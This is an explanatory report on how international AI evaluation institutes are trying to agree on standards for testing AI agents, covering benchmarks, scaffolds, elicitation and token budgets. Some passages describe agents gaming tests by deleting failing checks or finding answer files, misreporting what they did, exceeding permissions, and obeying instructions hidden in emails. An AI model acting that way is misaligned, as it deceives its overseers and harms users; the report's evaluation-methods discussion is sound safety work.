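# Joint international positions on evaluating AI agents, and the role of open benchmarks in shared standards

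## Who is trying to agree, and on what

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Several governments have public institutes that test agents and the AI models inside them. Ten of these institutes have worked together since November 2024 in a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They want an institute in Singapore, for example, to be able to read a test result from Canada, see how the testers got it, and use it.

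Agreeing on how to test agents is difficult. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the Network's first joint test in 2024, on an ordinary language model. Even small differences in method affected the results, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024). Testers' methods can differ in many more ways when they evaluate agents.

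### From chatbot to agent

If someone asks a chatbot how to get to Lisbon by Friday, it may give a wrong answer, or even recommend a flight that does not exist, but no money is spent until the person acts on the answer.

Now suppose the same person gives the job to an agent that can read their email and use their payment card. The agent searches the inbox for the time of the meeting, opens an airline's site, picks a flight, pays, and emails the itinerary to a colleague. If it misreads the date, the person has a ticket for the wrong day. It might also pay twice, forward the wrong attachment, or report a booking that never went through.

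The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) draws the same contrast in customer service, where a chatbot can invent a refund policy, while an agent can pay out the wrong refund, claim to have done something it hasn't, or go beyond what its operator permitted.

A tester who reads only the agent's last message ("Your flight is booked") will miss most of what matters. The tester has to check whether the airline's records, or a realistic copy of them, contain a booking for the right day. The tester also has to review the agent's steps, since an agent can book the right flight and still open private messages it had no reason to open. Finally, the tester has to compare what the agent did with what it told the user, a comparison the Singapore AI Safety Institute treats as a separate measurement. All of this should happen in a sandbox,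 an isolated environment where a mistake can't charge anyone's real card.

The institute says a tester can compare an agent's actions with the expected sequence where a business has fixed the procedure. But an agent that can choose its own steps may reach the right booking in a way the tester didn't anticipate, and the institute cautions against marking it down for that.

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which together let it act, see what happened and act again. The model is the trained core, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Best Practice* (2026), the first joint guidance from members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent with the same elements: tools, a loop of decisions, and independence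 in working out how to do the task. Because the scaffold is part of the agent, the same model in two scaffolds makes two agents, which can get different scores.

The Singapore institute describes chatbots and agents as lying on a spectrum, from a simple question-and-answer bot to a system that handles complex tasks with very little human oversight. A chatbot that can look up an order but cannot change it falls in between.

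A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as two hundred travel requests and a rule for deciding whether each booking is correct. An evaluation is the whole planned test, including the tasks, the conditions under which the agent runs, the scoring and the report. Two institutes can therefore run different evaluations with the same benchmark, for example if one allows the agent ten minutes per booking and the other allows an hour.

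The terms themselves are not settled. The Network's *Best Practice* calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the larger exercise a "testing run", but notes in a footnote that others call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the larger exercise an "evaluation". This report follows that wider usage.

### Four kinds of openness

A benchmark can be open in at least four ways, and may be open in some but not others.

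Anyone can read open tasks, so outsiders can find mistakes in them, such as a travel request that no available flight satisfies. But published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which then score higher than they would on unseen tasks. The Network's guidance suggests keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce this risk. A benchmark's owner can therefore make its tasks partly open by publishing the questions and withholding the answers.

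Open code means that anyone can get the software that runs the test. This matters little for a multiple-choice quiz, but the code may be most of an agent's test, because it supplies the imitation airline site and inbox and determines what the agent can do with them. An institute that had the two hundred travel requests but not this software would have to build its own airline site, and would end up with a somewhat different test.

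Open scoring means anyone can see how the testers turn behaviour into a score, such as whether a booking at the right time but the wrong airport counts as a failure or half a success. When a language model does the scoring from written criteria, outsiders need the criteria, the model's name and its settings.

Open results can be as limited as an average score on a web page, or they can include transcripts, which record what the agent saw, wrote and did in each run. The Network's *Best Practice* asks evaluators to keep complete logs, along with the model version and the exact version of the code, because summary figures are insufficient on their own. It does not ask them to publish the logs.

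The members have argued over how much to publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for enough disclosure that readers can understand and trust a result. It also recommends withholding some material, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), including test data on cyberattacks and on chemical or biological hazards, which could help an attacker or leak into training data. Publishing a travel benchmark would hardly help an attacker, but a benchmark of hacking tasks may have to keep all its tasks private, though its scoring could still be open.

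### The Network and its ten members

The British and American governments announced the first two institutes, one each, at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, according to Time. At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network to connect them with the institutes that other governments were founding.

Three of the Network's ten members are in Asia (Japan, Singapore and South Korea), three in Europe (the United Kingdom, France and the EU itself) and two in North America (the United States and Canada). The other two are Kenya and Australia. France is represented both directly and through the EU. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but neither is among the ten. The United States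 confirmed Kenya as the last member in September 2024. China attended the 2023 summit but is not a member, an absence that Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted at the time.

The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Their agenda covered testing, risk assessment and synthetic content (images, audio and text made by AI). Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) attended the second meeting, held in Paris during the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

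By the Network's third meeting, held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver in July 2025, the word "safety" had become awkward. The British institute had changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that someone had proposed renaming the Network too, but the proposal failed after some members objected. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) records that the meeting took decisions on the Network's priorities and governance. The attendance list published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) includes all ten members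 except Kenya.

The objections lasted less than five months. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes took its present name in early December 2025, when its members met in San Diego alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, with CAISI as host. The official explanation, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), is that the name reflects "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, had seen a draft document that called the change a "re-focus".

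How much the work changed is less clear. Testing was among the Network's priorities from the start, and the members had finished a joint test before their first meeting. But the new name doesn't mention the synthetic-content work, and the stated purpose has shifted from mostly understanding risks and minimising harm in 2024 to mostly trust, adoption and growth in the December 2025 announcement.

The United Kingdom also became Network Coordinator at the San Diego meeting. In Vancouver, members had already chosen Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, as their next chair (Goo, 2025, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*). The two British accounts describe the coordinator's job as organising and drafting, and neither gives it authority over the other nine members. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), UK AISI undertook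 to lead the work of turning members' discussions into detailed best-practice documents during 2026.

The same post announced that members would next meet at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, held on 16–21 February 2026 (IAPS, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In July 2026 they met in Seoul, again alongside ICML, as they completed their first joint guidance. It covers automated tests of language models and excludes agent evaluations. UK AISI wrote afterwards that agents would get particular attention in the next round.

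The members do not all have the same aims. In its 2025 briefing note for the Canadian minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada hoped for internationally recognised standards on which many countries could base their AI safety policies. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it mentions only voluntary standards developed with industry. These two aims are compatible as long as the members are writing advice on how to run a test, but may be less so once somebody proposes to make the advice compulsory.

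### Statement, guidance, test, standard, law

News reports tend to describe everything that governments do together on AI as an "agreement". The word covers instruments with very different force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Governments or their institutes, together | Nobody in law; signatories take on a political commitment at most | The Network's mission statement of November 2024 |
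| Joint guidance | Institutes, together | Nobody; evaluators choose whether to follow it | The Network's guidance of July 2026 |
| Joint test | Institutes that run an agreed test and publish what they learned | Nobody; a score creates no duty for the developer | The Network's agent-testing exercise of July 2025 |
| Formal standard | A standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Those who adopt it, and those whose contracts or laws require it | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |
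| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope, usually with penalties | The EU's AI Act |

A joint statement can attract many signatories because it commits them to little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* reported that the declaration from the New Delhi summit had the support of 86 countries and contained no concrete commitments. *Mission statement* (2024), the founding text of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is more specific but just as cautious. It sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Each area's paragraph opens with "We plan" and contains either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could do nothing without breaking a promise.

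Joint guidance is more useful to a working tester because it gives instructions. The July 2026 document is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test a system without being its developer or regulator, and its instructions are typically worded with "should". It is easy to confuse with a single country's guidance, especially because it builds openly on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST wrote that draft to cover agent systems as well as language models, so on this point one member's advice already covers more than the guidance all ten have agreed on.

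The Network's joint tests have so far been closer to experiments in how to test than to inspections. The 2025 exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, and it did not give any model a pass or fail that a regulator could act on. Its purpose was to build "better, shared ways" to test agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

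Standards and laws come from other bodies. A standards organisation works through committees and formal votes, and its standards are voluntary until a customer writes them into a contract or a legislature refers to them. Only a law binds a company that does not want to take part. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage the risks of AI remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun turning some practices into legal requirements.

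Everything the Network has produced is voluntary. The Network cannot make a developer hand over a model or make a member adopt a method, even one that member helped write. Some members do have legal powers at home. The European Commission's AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, helps enforce the AI Act, but that authority comes from European law and does not extend beyond it.

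## What a joint position on agent testing can say

Network members already agree on eight points about how to test advanced AI. They discussed these points in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI published the list in February 2026 under the heading "Consensus areas". The same post listed five questions that the members and AI companies had left open.

### Eight points of agreement

The eight points cover tests of any advanced AI. None mentions agents and only one mentions scaffolds, so testers have to infer from general wording what most of the points require of an agent test. The flight-booking agent described earlier can serve as an example.

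1. Evaluators should set clear objectives before they design or run a test, and state them in the report. "Can this agent book flights?" is too vague. A tester might want to know whether the agent can ever complete a very difficult booking, or how often it gets ordinary bookings right, and these call for different tasks and different scoring.

2. Evaluators should describe their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test. For an agent, that includes the scaffold, the tools and the time limit as well as the model and the prompts. It also requires a stored copy of the airline's site, since the real one changes its fares all day and nobody could repeat yesterday's run on it. Private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to check or build on, as Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, points out.

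3. Evaluators should match the testing conditions to the purpose, which may be to find the best performance a model can reach or its performance in ordinary use. An agent's budget matters a great deal here. Fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially those with newer models, according to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), and some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An institute that wants to know the most damage a hacking agent could do has to pay for long runs. For the booking agent, a realistic budget is whatever a customer would pay for.

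4. Evaluators should check the quality of both the design and the results, even when resources are limited. Agents can get high scores by cheating, for example by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file that somebody left in the test environment, and a tester may notice only by reading the transcript. The benchmark needs checking too. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks frequently turn up flaws, including scoring programs that miss failures and test software that an agent can exploit.

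5. Evaluators should report each evaluation separately, with the elicitation they used. A report on the booking agent should therefore keep its success rate apart from its resistance to malicious emails. If the tester tried the same model in two scaffolds, readers need two results.

6. Evaluators should make the headline findings understandable to non-specialists. This is harder than it sounds for an agent. "It booked 80% of trips correctly" is easy to understand, but a minister also needs to know whether the other 20% ended with an apology or with a charge to somebody's card.

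7. Evaluators should strengthen validity, by giving uncertainty estimates and by using realistic scaffolds and budgets. An agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday, so one run per task says little about how dependable it is.

8. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Translating the user's request is not enough for an agent, which also reads websites and emails. An American writes 3/4 for 4 March and a Briton writes it for 3 April, and an agent that confuses them buys the wrong ticket in perfect English.

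### Five open questions

In February the members had not settled whether evaluations should use risk models, what evaluators should test first when resources are short, how much they should disclose, or how flexible report templates should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how, which is the open question that bears most directly on agents.

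UK AISI reported after the Seoul meeting that three institutes had published answers by July. Singapore's was on testing systems, Canada's on disclosure and France's on priorities. The list includes no answer on risk models or report templates.

A risk model is a theory of how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm. For a hacking agent, the theory might be that a criminal with little skill uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's network and break in, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom. An evaluator who starts from this theory will test whether the agent can break into a network like a hospital's, and will care less about how it does on exam questions about hacking. But some participants in San Diego noted that evaluations don't always measure risk. A run on a public benchmark may only be meant to show which of two models writes better code.

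The European Commission's AI Office in practice treats risk models as part of evaluation, at least for its own purposes. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, says the office selected it to develop risk models and tailored evaluations that will support enforcement of the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the office needs some way to connect a test score to a harm the law covers. An institute that only compares two models on coding tasks doesn't need this. A joint position could accommodate both by asking for a risk model only when a report draws a conclusion about risk.

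According to UK AISI's summary, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) recommends that evaluators set priorities by first establishing what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests, run deeper ones if those show a signal, and state the limitations in the report.

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether its staff may use an agent that reads their email. The main worry is that a stranger could hide an instruction in a message ("forward this inbox to me") and the agent would obey. A tester might begin with twenty such messages. If the agent obeys six of them, the ministry can refuse it without running a larger test. If it obeys none, that is only weak evidence of safety, because an agent that obeyed 14% of such messages would still get through twenty without a failure about one time in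 twenty. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes roughly 300 trials without a failure. Refusing an agent can therefore take far fewer trials than approving one, and a joint clause based on the French advice should not let evaluators stop just because a small test found nothing.

European officials have approached the same problem through the law. The AI Office co-wrote a paper on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend a tiered approach that reserves costly safety tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The capability threshold fits models better than agents, because a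 fairly weak model can do a lot of harm if its scaffold gives it a company's bank login. For agents, the tiers would have to depend on access too.

### NIST's draft and the Network's guidance

The most detailed government advice behind the Network's work is American. CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. An automated benchmark evaluation is one in which software, often another language model, scores the answers. The draft has three parts, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*:

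- defining the objectives and selecting benchmarks
- implementing and running the evaluation
- analysing and reporting the results

CAISI called the practices "preliminary" and asked readers which were established and which were still emerging. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective, and asked NIST to give reliability the same standing as accuracy. For example, two booking agents might both be 70% accurate, with one failing on the same three kinds of trip every time and the other failing on a random three trips in ten. Only the first agent's owner can learn which trips to book by hand.

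The draft does not seem to have a final version yet. The Network's guidance of July 2026 still links to the January text.

The members took three principles for designing a test from that text: comparability, external validity (conditions like those of real use) and cost control. They refer readers to it for detail at almost every step. Their own additions are mostly about elicitation and mostly for third-party evaluators.

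The main addition is a rule against tuning a test on the tasks used for the final score. The Network's guidance recommends splitting a benchmark into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five tasks to explore, typically 70–80% of the tasks to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result. According to a footnote, these percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

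The footnote matters for agents because their tasks are long and expensive, and benchmarks may contain few of them. If a benchmark has forty tasks, the rule leaves about ten for the final score. An agent that succeeds on five of those ten has a 50% success rate, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 16 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 20% to 80%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre agent from a good one. Repeating the runs would measure how consistent the agent is on those ten tasks but not how well it does on others. Guidance for agents will need a different split or larger benchmarks.

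The Network's guidance follows the first two parts of the American draft and mostly omits the third. It includes instructions for evaluators to keep records and give uncertainty estimates, but the interpretation of results is out of scope. This omission is odd because several of the eight points agreed in February are about reporting.

### What the guidance leaves out

The members left agent evaluations out of the July guidance because such tests raise extra questions of method, including how reliable the agent is, how to design the scaffold and how to configure the sandbox. They refer readers to four other works:

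- NIST AI 800-2
- *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents
- *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues
- *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu and colleagues

None of these documents is a joint position. Two institutes could each follow the Network's advice to look elsewhere, choose different documents from the list, and end up with different tests.

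The exclusion is only partial, though. The members say their practices also apply to many agent evaluations, and some of the advice makes most sense for agents. For example, they warn evaluators about models that delete failing checks from a program to pass, and suggest careful sandboxing and automated scans of transcripts to address this.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These exclusions may turn out to matter more than the exclusion of agents. A propensity evaluation could test whether a booking agent opens private messages without a reason, and a red team could test whether it obeys an instruction hidden in an email. A future document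 that added agents but kept these two exclusions would cover how well an agent works but miss much of what people fear from it.

UK AISI promised after Seoul that agents would get particular attention, but it gave no date and did not say whether to expect a new document or a revision. Nothing further on agents seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

A wider group met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss research on AI safety. More than a hundred people from thirteen countries contributed to the resulting report, including staff from Chinese research bodies and several of the Network's institutes. They set out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, making its actions traceable and being able to interrupt it. The contributors presented these principles as a scientific consensus, and the report does not bind any government. But it suggests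 that a statement on agents could attract support well beyond the Network's ten members.

### What governments could sign

Some clauses would only restate for agents what the members have already accepted in general. Under these clauses, evaluators would state the purpose of a test in advance, describe the method, check the results, give the uncertainty and report each evaluation separately. Members could sign these clauses without changing their positions, and the clauses need little new research.

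The members could realistically agree on a second group of clauses, though they have not yet done so. These would require evaluators to record the agent's scaffold, tools, permissions and budget, run it in a sandbox, score its conduct as well as the outcome, and repeat each task. The members can draw on their joint agent tests in 2025, in which the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). NIST's draft also already covers agents. Such clauses would mainly require some paperwork and computing time from each government, since each would remain free to decide what to do about the results.

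Held-out tasks probably belong in this group too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes NIST's plan to start a voluntary programme in the summer of 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases and cautioned against reading too much into early results, which will come from only a few tasks. A shared set of held-out tasks would be harder to arrange than a national one because ten governments would have to agree on who keeps the tasks secret.

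It is less clear whether a joint position can include rules on the independence of evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls on AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. It says that these evaluators should not be owned by an AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Governments could adopt the rule on payment quite easily. The details of access are less settled, and the AI Office has been asking experts for advice on them in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

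Governments are unlikely to agree on common pass marks soon. The Singapore AI Safety Institute observes that no universal standard exists, because so much depends on where a system is used. A 95% success rate might be excellent for an agent that drafts replies to customers but unacceptable for one that pays invoices. Even for a single task, governments would have to agree on a scaffold and a budget before a pass mark meant the same thing in two countries.

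Binding thresholds are even further off. The European Commission has described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and the United States speaks only of voluntary standards. The EU has the strongest AI law of any member, but it can hardly commit nine others to requirements for agents that it has not yet decided on at home. Clauses on groups of agents that work together would also be premature. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found no solid frameworks for evaluating such groups.

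### Whether general points constrain anyone

A critic could fairly say that the eight points are so general that nobody could break them. The members want evaluations to be repeatable "in principle". They also call for quality checks without saying how many, so an evaluator who read one transcript out of a thousand could claim to have complied.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions that are hard to compare and that providers still partly set themselves. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose that they made these decisions.

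The usual reply is that test results have to be comparable first. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across providers because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes it harder to tell whether a provider has assessed the risks adequately. A limit on hacking agents would have the same problem. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any agent that solved more than 20% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. A developer whose agent scored 30% with an hour per task could cut the time to ten minutes, report 15% and avoid the safeguards. Because the strictness of a threshold depends on the test conditions, governments have to fix those conditions first. Martino Lena's own remedy, a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without dictating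 them, is a step in this direction.

The reply is right about the order, but that doesn't excuse the vagueness of the eight points. The members' advice on splitting a benchmark shows that they can be specific. Comparability also doesn't require governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which is where they really differ. A joint position on agents could therefore be much more exact than the February list without setting a pass mark. It needs clauses that an outsider can check by reading the evaluator's report, so that any omission is obvious.

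### Ten clauses that a coalition could sign

The following text is this report's own illustration, and no government has proposed or signed it. It draws on points the members have agreed on and clauses they seem able to agree on. It would bind signatories only in the evaluations they run or pay for.

1. Before the first scored run, the evaluator records what the test will measure, who will use the result, and which results would change that user's decision. If the report draws a conclusion about a risk, it explains how the measured behaviour could lead to harm.

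2. The report identifies the exact version of the model and the scaffold, and lists every tool and permission the agent had. If any of these changes, the evaluator treats the result as belonging to a different agent.

3. The report gives the limits on time, tokens and attempts, and explains whether the evaluator chose them to find the agent's best performance or to imitate ordinary use.

4. The evaluator runs the agent in a sandbox from which it cannot affect real people, accounts or systems. The report discloses any connection to the internet and the reason for it.

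5. The evaluator scores the final outcome and the agent's conduct separately. The conduct score counts actions outside the agent's permissions and false claims about what it did.

6. The evaluator runs each task at least five times and reports the number of tasks, the number of runs and a 95% interval. (Five is a placeholder. Signatories would have to weigh precision against cost, and might accept fewer runs for the longest tasks.)

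7. The evaluator keeps every transcript, and people read a random sample as well as any that look suspicious. The report gives the size of the sample and the number of runs in which the agent cheated. If a language model did some of the reading, the report shows how often it agreed with the human readers.

8. Before using a benchmark, the evaluator feeds the scoring program some solutions known to be right and some known to be wrong, and reports any that it misjudged. The evaluator also states which tasks were public before the model's training ended.

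9. The evaluator tests the agent in the main languages of the places where people will use it. The websites, documents and messages that the agent reads are in those languages too.

10. The evaluator discloses who paid for the work and any other business with the developer, and accepts no payment that depends on the findings.

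## Fixing what is tested: the agent, its tools and its limits

Suppose a Canadian institute finds that an agent books 70% of trips correctly, and an institute in Singapore gets 55% with the same model. The gap may come from chance or from how each institute set up its agent. At least nine settings can produce such a gap. The institutes have to match these settings, or at least know where they differ, before they can compare the results.

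### The nine settings

Developers sometimes update a model without changing the name that customers see, so both institutes need to test exactly the same version. They should also use the same provider, the company whose computers run the model. The Network's guidance warns that the same model can have materially different abilities depending on the provider, because some providers accept less text at a time or store the model's numbers less precisely. With a lower text limit, an agent may lose track of a traveller's request for an aisle seat forty steps into a booking. The guidance suggests first running a few tasks and comparing the results with published scores, which should reveal a badly degraded copy. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before acting, and a higher setting usually improves the score but costs more.

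The scaffold determines what the model sees at each step. On a long task, the record of earlier steps becomes too long for the model to take in, and a good scaffold replaces it with a summary so the agent can continue. The same model will do worse on long tasks if the scaffold can't do this.

Tools with the same name can differ. One institute's "browser" may give the agent the text of a web page, while another's gives it an image from which it has to read the text.

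Permissions determine what the agent may do with its tools. If the booking agent may reserve a seat but needs a person to confirm before it pays, a scoring program that checks for paid tickets will give it zero. Letting the agent pay raises its success rate but also gives it more ways to waste money.

The budget limits the agent's tokens, time or spending, and a low budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A token limit is easier to reproduce than a time limit, because an agent on a slow computer completes fewer steps per hour.

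The number of attempts can change a score more than any of these. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 20% of single attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.8⁵). The 20% figure matters to a traveller booking through an agent, who wants one correct ticket and no wrong ones, while the 67% figure matters more for a hacking agent, whose user can keep trying.

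Safeguards are the developer's protections against misuse, such as filters that block help with hacking. An agent with its safeguards on may refuse most of the tasks in a hacking benchmark and score close to zero, even though the model can do much more. Turning the safeguards off gives a better measure of ability, but the public usually can't get that configuration. The Network asks evaluators to record whether they left the safeguards on or turned them off, their reasons, and any attempt to get around the safeguards.

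Internet access can raise an agent's score legitimately, by letting it download a tool it needs or read a manual, but it can also let the agent find the benchmark's answers. The Network advises evaluators to turn access off where the task doesn't need it.

Finally, people can help an agent. If it asks "Which Portland?" and a tester answers, it will probably complete a task it would otherwise probably have failed. Testers also help less visibly, by restarting a crashed run or replacing a missing file. They should count these interventions and describe them in the report.

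### One scaffold for everyone, or the best one for each model

An institute that compares several models can put them all in a common scaffold to see what difference the model makes when everything else stays the same. Alternatively, it can look for the scaffold that suits each model best, to see how much each can do when it is set up well.

The two methods can rank models differently. Suppose model A books 60% of trips correctly in the common scaffold and model B books 50%, but after a week of adjustments A reaches 65% and B reaches 75%. The first pair of results is more relevant to an airline putting a new model into its existing software. An institute studying what a determined criminal could do with a hacking agent needs the second pair, because the criminal will also look for the best scaffold.

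A common scaffold may favour a model whose developer trained it with similar tools. The best-scaffold score depends on how much effort the tester put into finding a good scaffold, so an institute with more staff may report a higher score for the same model. An institute that reports this score therefore needs to state how many set-ups it tried for each model and how long it spent.

Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should always score a model's outputs in the same way, but how strictly they standardise the prompts and settings used to generate them depends on the question. This is sensible, though it leaves two institutes free to choose different prompts and settings. In a joint test, the institutes should probably use the common scaffold first. If they can't get similar results with it, they have little reason to trust a comparison between scaffolds each has tuned separately. They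 can report best-scaffold scores separately.

A buyer may need neither. The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues for testing the entire AI system because that is what people actually use. According to UK AISI's summary, its advice covers the whole course of such a test:

- identify the risks that matter for the system
- build a realistic environment and a representative set of cases
- choose measures of both the outcome and the way the agent reached it
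- combine fixed rules, language models and people in the scoring

A ministry that wants to buy a booking agent would test it with the seller's scaffold, the ministry's travel rules and a copy of the ministry's email system. A good model could still fail this test if the seller had connected it to the wrong calendar.

A result from testing a whole system is hard to reuse. It doesn't show whether the model or a tool, such as a calendar, caused a failure, and it may no longer hold when the seller changes either one. A test of the model in a common scaffold is less realistic, but another country is more likely to be able to use its results. Governments need both kinds of test, and readers have to be able to tell which kind a report describes.

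### Elicitation, step by step

Elicitation means adjusting an agent's prompts, tools and settings until a test shows the level of performance it is meant to measure, whether best or ordinary.

With a benchmark of two hundred travel requests, the Network's three-way split could work like this:

1. The evaluator writes down which level of ability the test should measure, and divides the requests into the three sets.

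2. The evaluator runs the agent on an exploratory set of four requests and reads the transcripts. Perhaps the agent keeps stopping to wait for a confirmation that nobody is there to give.

3. The evaluator uses a tuning set of 150 requests to try out changes. For each change, the evaluator records the reason and the effect, including for settings that end up in the bin.

4. The evaluator fixes the final set-up.

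5. The evaluator runs the agent on the remaining 46 requests and reports only this result.

The separation matters because luck can look like improvement. Suppose a tester tries twenty prompts on the same 46 requests, and each prompt has a 50% chance of success on every request. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 46), or about 7 percentage points. The best of the twenty scores will on average be nearly two standard errors too high, so the tester would report about 64% for an agent whose true rate is 50%. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh requests removes this error, as long as nobody looks at them during tuning.

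Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. METR, whose *Example Protocol* the Network recommends for agent tests, asks evaluators to sort failures by whether they could easily fix them. Some failures are spurious, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions. METR lets evaluators correct these even in the final set, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success. Others are real limitations, such as losing track of the goal halfway through. Evaluators should try to fix these on the development tasks but must not fix them in the final run. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task could hurt another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes on short bookings but run out of tokens on long ones.

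METR designed this method to avoid underestimating what a dangerous model could do with moderate extra work. It presented the categories as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Repairs in the final set also let the evaluator raise the score. Two institutes could follow the method in good faith and still disagree about whether a failure is a bug to repair or a limitation of the model. The easiest solution is to publish the score before and after repairs, with a list of the repairs, so that another institute can check them against the transcripts.

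### How the budget changes the score

UK AISI's hacking tests provide the clearest evidence on token budgets. Working with Irregular, an AI security company, the institute found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

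Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the institute's illustration, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. For the same agent, a tester who stopped at 4 million tokens would report about 10%, and one who stopped at 25 million would report about 25%.

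The pattern also held on longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps, and found that performance did not plateau as the budget grew.

The token budget also changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. Researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the strongest models' time horizon at 80% reliability on its hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Two governments with different token limits could therefore disagree about how much time they have to prepare, even if they tested the same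 models.

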